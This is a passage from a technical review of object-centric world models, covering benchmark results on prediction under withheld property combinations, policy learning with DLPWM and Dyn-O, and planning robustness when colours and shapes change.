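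SAVi had also trained on images from these tasks, while DINO and R3M had not. This favoured SAVi, although R3M had about 25 times as many parameters. Chapin (2025), in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, partly addressed the objection about training data by finding that slot-based policies generalised better than policies with dense or whole-image features, even without pretraining on the task.

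### Predicting scenes with withheld combinations

A policy can fail for reasons unrelated to its model of the world, so testing prediction separately is useful. In *Imagine the Unseen World*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2023) reduced prediction to a single step without actions. Each scene contains two objects, and a fixed rule turns the first image into the second. One rule swaps the objects' shapes, so a blue cube and a red ball become a blue ball and a red cube. The model must produce the second image from the first.

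The benchmark has four rules in each of three visual worlds. All the test objects have combinations of properties that were withheld from training. Each training set includes a small core of combinations that covers every property value, plus 60% (easy), 40% (medium) or 20% (hard) of the other combinations not reserved for testing. The table gives the average LPIPS error on the withheld combinations. LPIPS compares images using the features of a pretrained network, and lower scores are better.

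| World and training set | Vision transformer | VAE | Slots | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, easy | 0.008 | 0.128 | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| Flat shapes, hard | 0.233 | 0.241 | 0.183 | 0.006 |
| Simple 3D objects, easy | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.011 |
| Simple 3D objects, hard | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| Textured 3D objects, easy | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.343 | 0.141 |
| Textured 3D objects, hard | 0.295 | 0.375 | 0.359 | 0.140 |

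Slots helped most in simple worlds with few training combinations. The slot model also did best on the medium set of simple 3D objects, with an error of 0.053 against 0.126 for the vision transformer, although Kim and colleagues write in their summary that the transformer did best on the medium sets. In the textured world, the slot model did worse than the transformer on every training set, which they attribute to Slot Attention's known difficulty in separating objects in complex scenes.

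The model that was given the true properties solved the tasks even on the hard sets, so the main obstacle was extracting the properties from the image. But this model also failed when training included only the core combinations, because each shape always appeared with the same colour and size in that training data.

### DLPWM's good predictions and poor policies

An accurate world model does not guarantee that a policy using it will act well. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano et al., 2025) introduced DLPWM, a reconstruction-based world model that combines object-centric and disentangled codes. It represents a scene as a set of particles, each with separate values for position, depth, scale, transparency and appearance. The researchers expected this separation to help policies handle new combinations of properties.

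Researchers compared the LPIPS errors of DLPWM and DreamerV3, a leading world model that has a single code for the whole scene. Both learned from recordings of a simulated robot arm lifting objects. The objects came in three shapes and three colours, and training included seven of the nine shape-colour pairings.

| Test | DreamerV3 | DLPWM |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, familiar pairings | 0.102 | 0.066 |
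| Reconstruction, withheld pairings | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Prediction over 15 steps, familiar pairings | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Prediction over 15 steps, withheld pairings | 0.118 | 0.118 |

DLPWM reconstructed images better than DreamerV3, and the two models predicted about equally well. Ferraro and colleagues describe DLPWM as robust to several visual changes, but DreamerV3 also did no worse on the withheld pairings. The test was therefore too easy to show that separating objects and properties helps. It also covered only two pairings and two training runs per model.

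The researchers then trained policies on the ordinary cube-lifting task, with no pairings withheld. The DLPWM policies learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it, and they earned less reward than DreamerV3's. This happened with two networks for combining the particles, so the choice of network is unlikely to be the only cause.

To look for an explanation, Ferraro and colleagues examined how the cube's code changed around 39 moments of contact with the arm. The code should change once the arm starts to move the cube, but the cube's position, scale and appearance values already shifted in the ten frames before contact, when only the arm was moving. The policy may therefore have received misleading information just when it needed to position the gripper precisely. An average over whole images could easily hide such errors, because they affect few frames and few pixels.

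This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers suggest smoothing each object's code over time, and an improvement in grasping would support their account. The failure also occurred with a familiar cube, so it is evidence of a general control problem rather than a failure to generalise to new objects.

### Dyn-O on new game levels

*Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result in Procgen, a collection of two-dimensional video games with automatically generated levels. The method builds its slots from the features of Cosmos, a large pretrained image encoder. Training starts with object outlines from a segmentation model and gradually removes them, so that the finished model can find objects by itself. A second network then predicts how the slots will change.

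The models learned from the first 200 levels of each game and then predicted 20 steps ahead in 500 new levels. DreamerV3 used the same Cosmos features. The table also includes a version of Dyn-O that predicts 196 patch vectors instead of 31 to 63 slots. FVD measures how much the predicted videos, as a group, differ from real ones, and SSIM measures structural similarity between images.

| Model | LPIPS (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
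|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.42 | 692.5 | 0.56 |
| Dyn-O with patches | 0.41 | 538.4 | 0.53 |
| Dyn-O with slots | 0.33 | 361.3 | 0.62 |

The comparison between slots and patches is the most informative, because most of the system stays the same. Slots gave better predictions with far fewer vectors, although part of the gain may come from the segmentation model. The advantage also varied between games, and in Caveflyer DreamerV3 had better LPIPS and SSIM scores than Dyn-O. The paper describes tests in seven games, but it gives detailed results for only six, and the published averages match those six.

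Wang and colleagues also trained policies on frozen Dyn-O slots in three games. In Starpilot, these policies earned an average reward of 19.2, compared with 8.8 for policies that used the Cosmos features directly. The slot-based policies used only the slots and did not plan with the world model. They trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so the experiment did not test whether they could generalise from a limited set of levels to new ones.

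The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, because they measured different things.

| Measurement | DLPWM | Dyn-O |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction under a shift | About equal to DreamerV3 on two withheld pairings | Better than DreamerV3 on new levels, on average |
| Policy without a shift | Worse than DreamerV3 at lifting a cube | Better than Cosmos features in three games |
| Policy under a shift | Not tested | Not tested |

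New levels are also a less controlled test than withheld pairings, because a new level can differ from the training levels in several ways at once. It is therefore unclear from the scores which changes the model can handle.

### Planning after colours and shapes change

Researchers often argue for object-centric world models on the grounds that they generalise better. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), for example, gives this as a reason to build a planning agent on slots. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (August 2026) tests the claim by measuring whether an agent can still reach its goals after the scene changes.

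The study compares three world models. One predicts slots built from frozen DINOv3 features, and DINO-WM predicts frozen DINOv2 patch features directly. The third, LeWM, learns a single vector for the whole scene from scratch. In the PushT task, a circular agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner generates 300 possible action sequences, predicts their outcomes, and uses the best 30 to generate new sequences, repeating this 30 times. For the slot model, it looks for the sequence that minimises

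J = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − zₖ‖²

Here ẑₖ is the predicted value of slot k, zₖ is its value in an image of the goal, and K is the number of slots. The formula works only if each slot keeps following the same object. If the slots for the agent and the block changed places, a perfect plan would appear to have failed.

When objects in PushT changed colour, the slot model had the highest success rate, DINO-WM declined moderately, and LeWM failed badly. A new background colour was difficult for all three. In a second task, where a robot arm moved a cube, both models with pretrained features stayed close to their normal success rates under every change, but LeWM fell almost to the level of random actions when the background colour or camera angle changed. This task is a less sensitive test because random actions succeed 48% of the time.

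Pretrained features seem to explain much of this robustness, since DINO-WM was also robust without slots. The slot model's smaller additional advantage could come from the slots or from its newer encoder. The comparison with LeWM doesn't isolate the effect of slots either, because LeWM lacks both slots and pretrained features.

Slot quality did matter in PushT under the training conditions. Across checkpoints of the same slot model, planning success correlated strongly with how well the slots separated the objects (0.96), although the gains levelled off once separation was good. Yoon and colleagues had found a negative correlation between separation and policy success, but they compared four different models that all separated the objects well (ARI between 0.91 and 0.94), so other differences between the models could easily have mattered more.

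All three world models failed when the agent or the block in PushT had a new shape. A blue T moves like a grey one, but an L-shaped block turns differently when the agent pushes it. Even with a perfect description of the new shape, the model would still need to predict how that shape responds to contact. The robot finger could reach a sphere after training only on cubes because the task did not depend on how the sphere would move.
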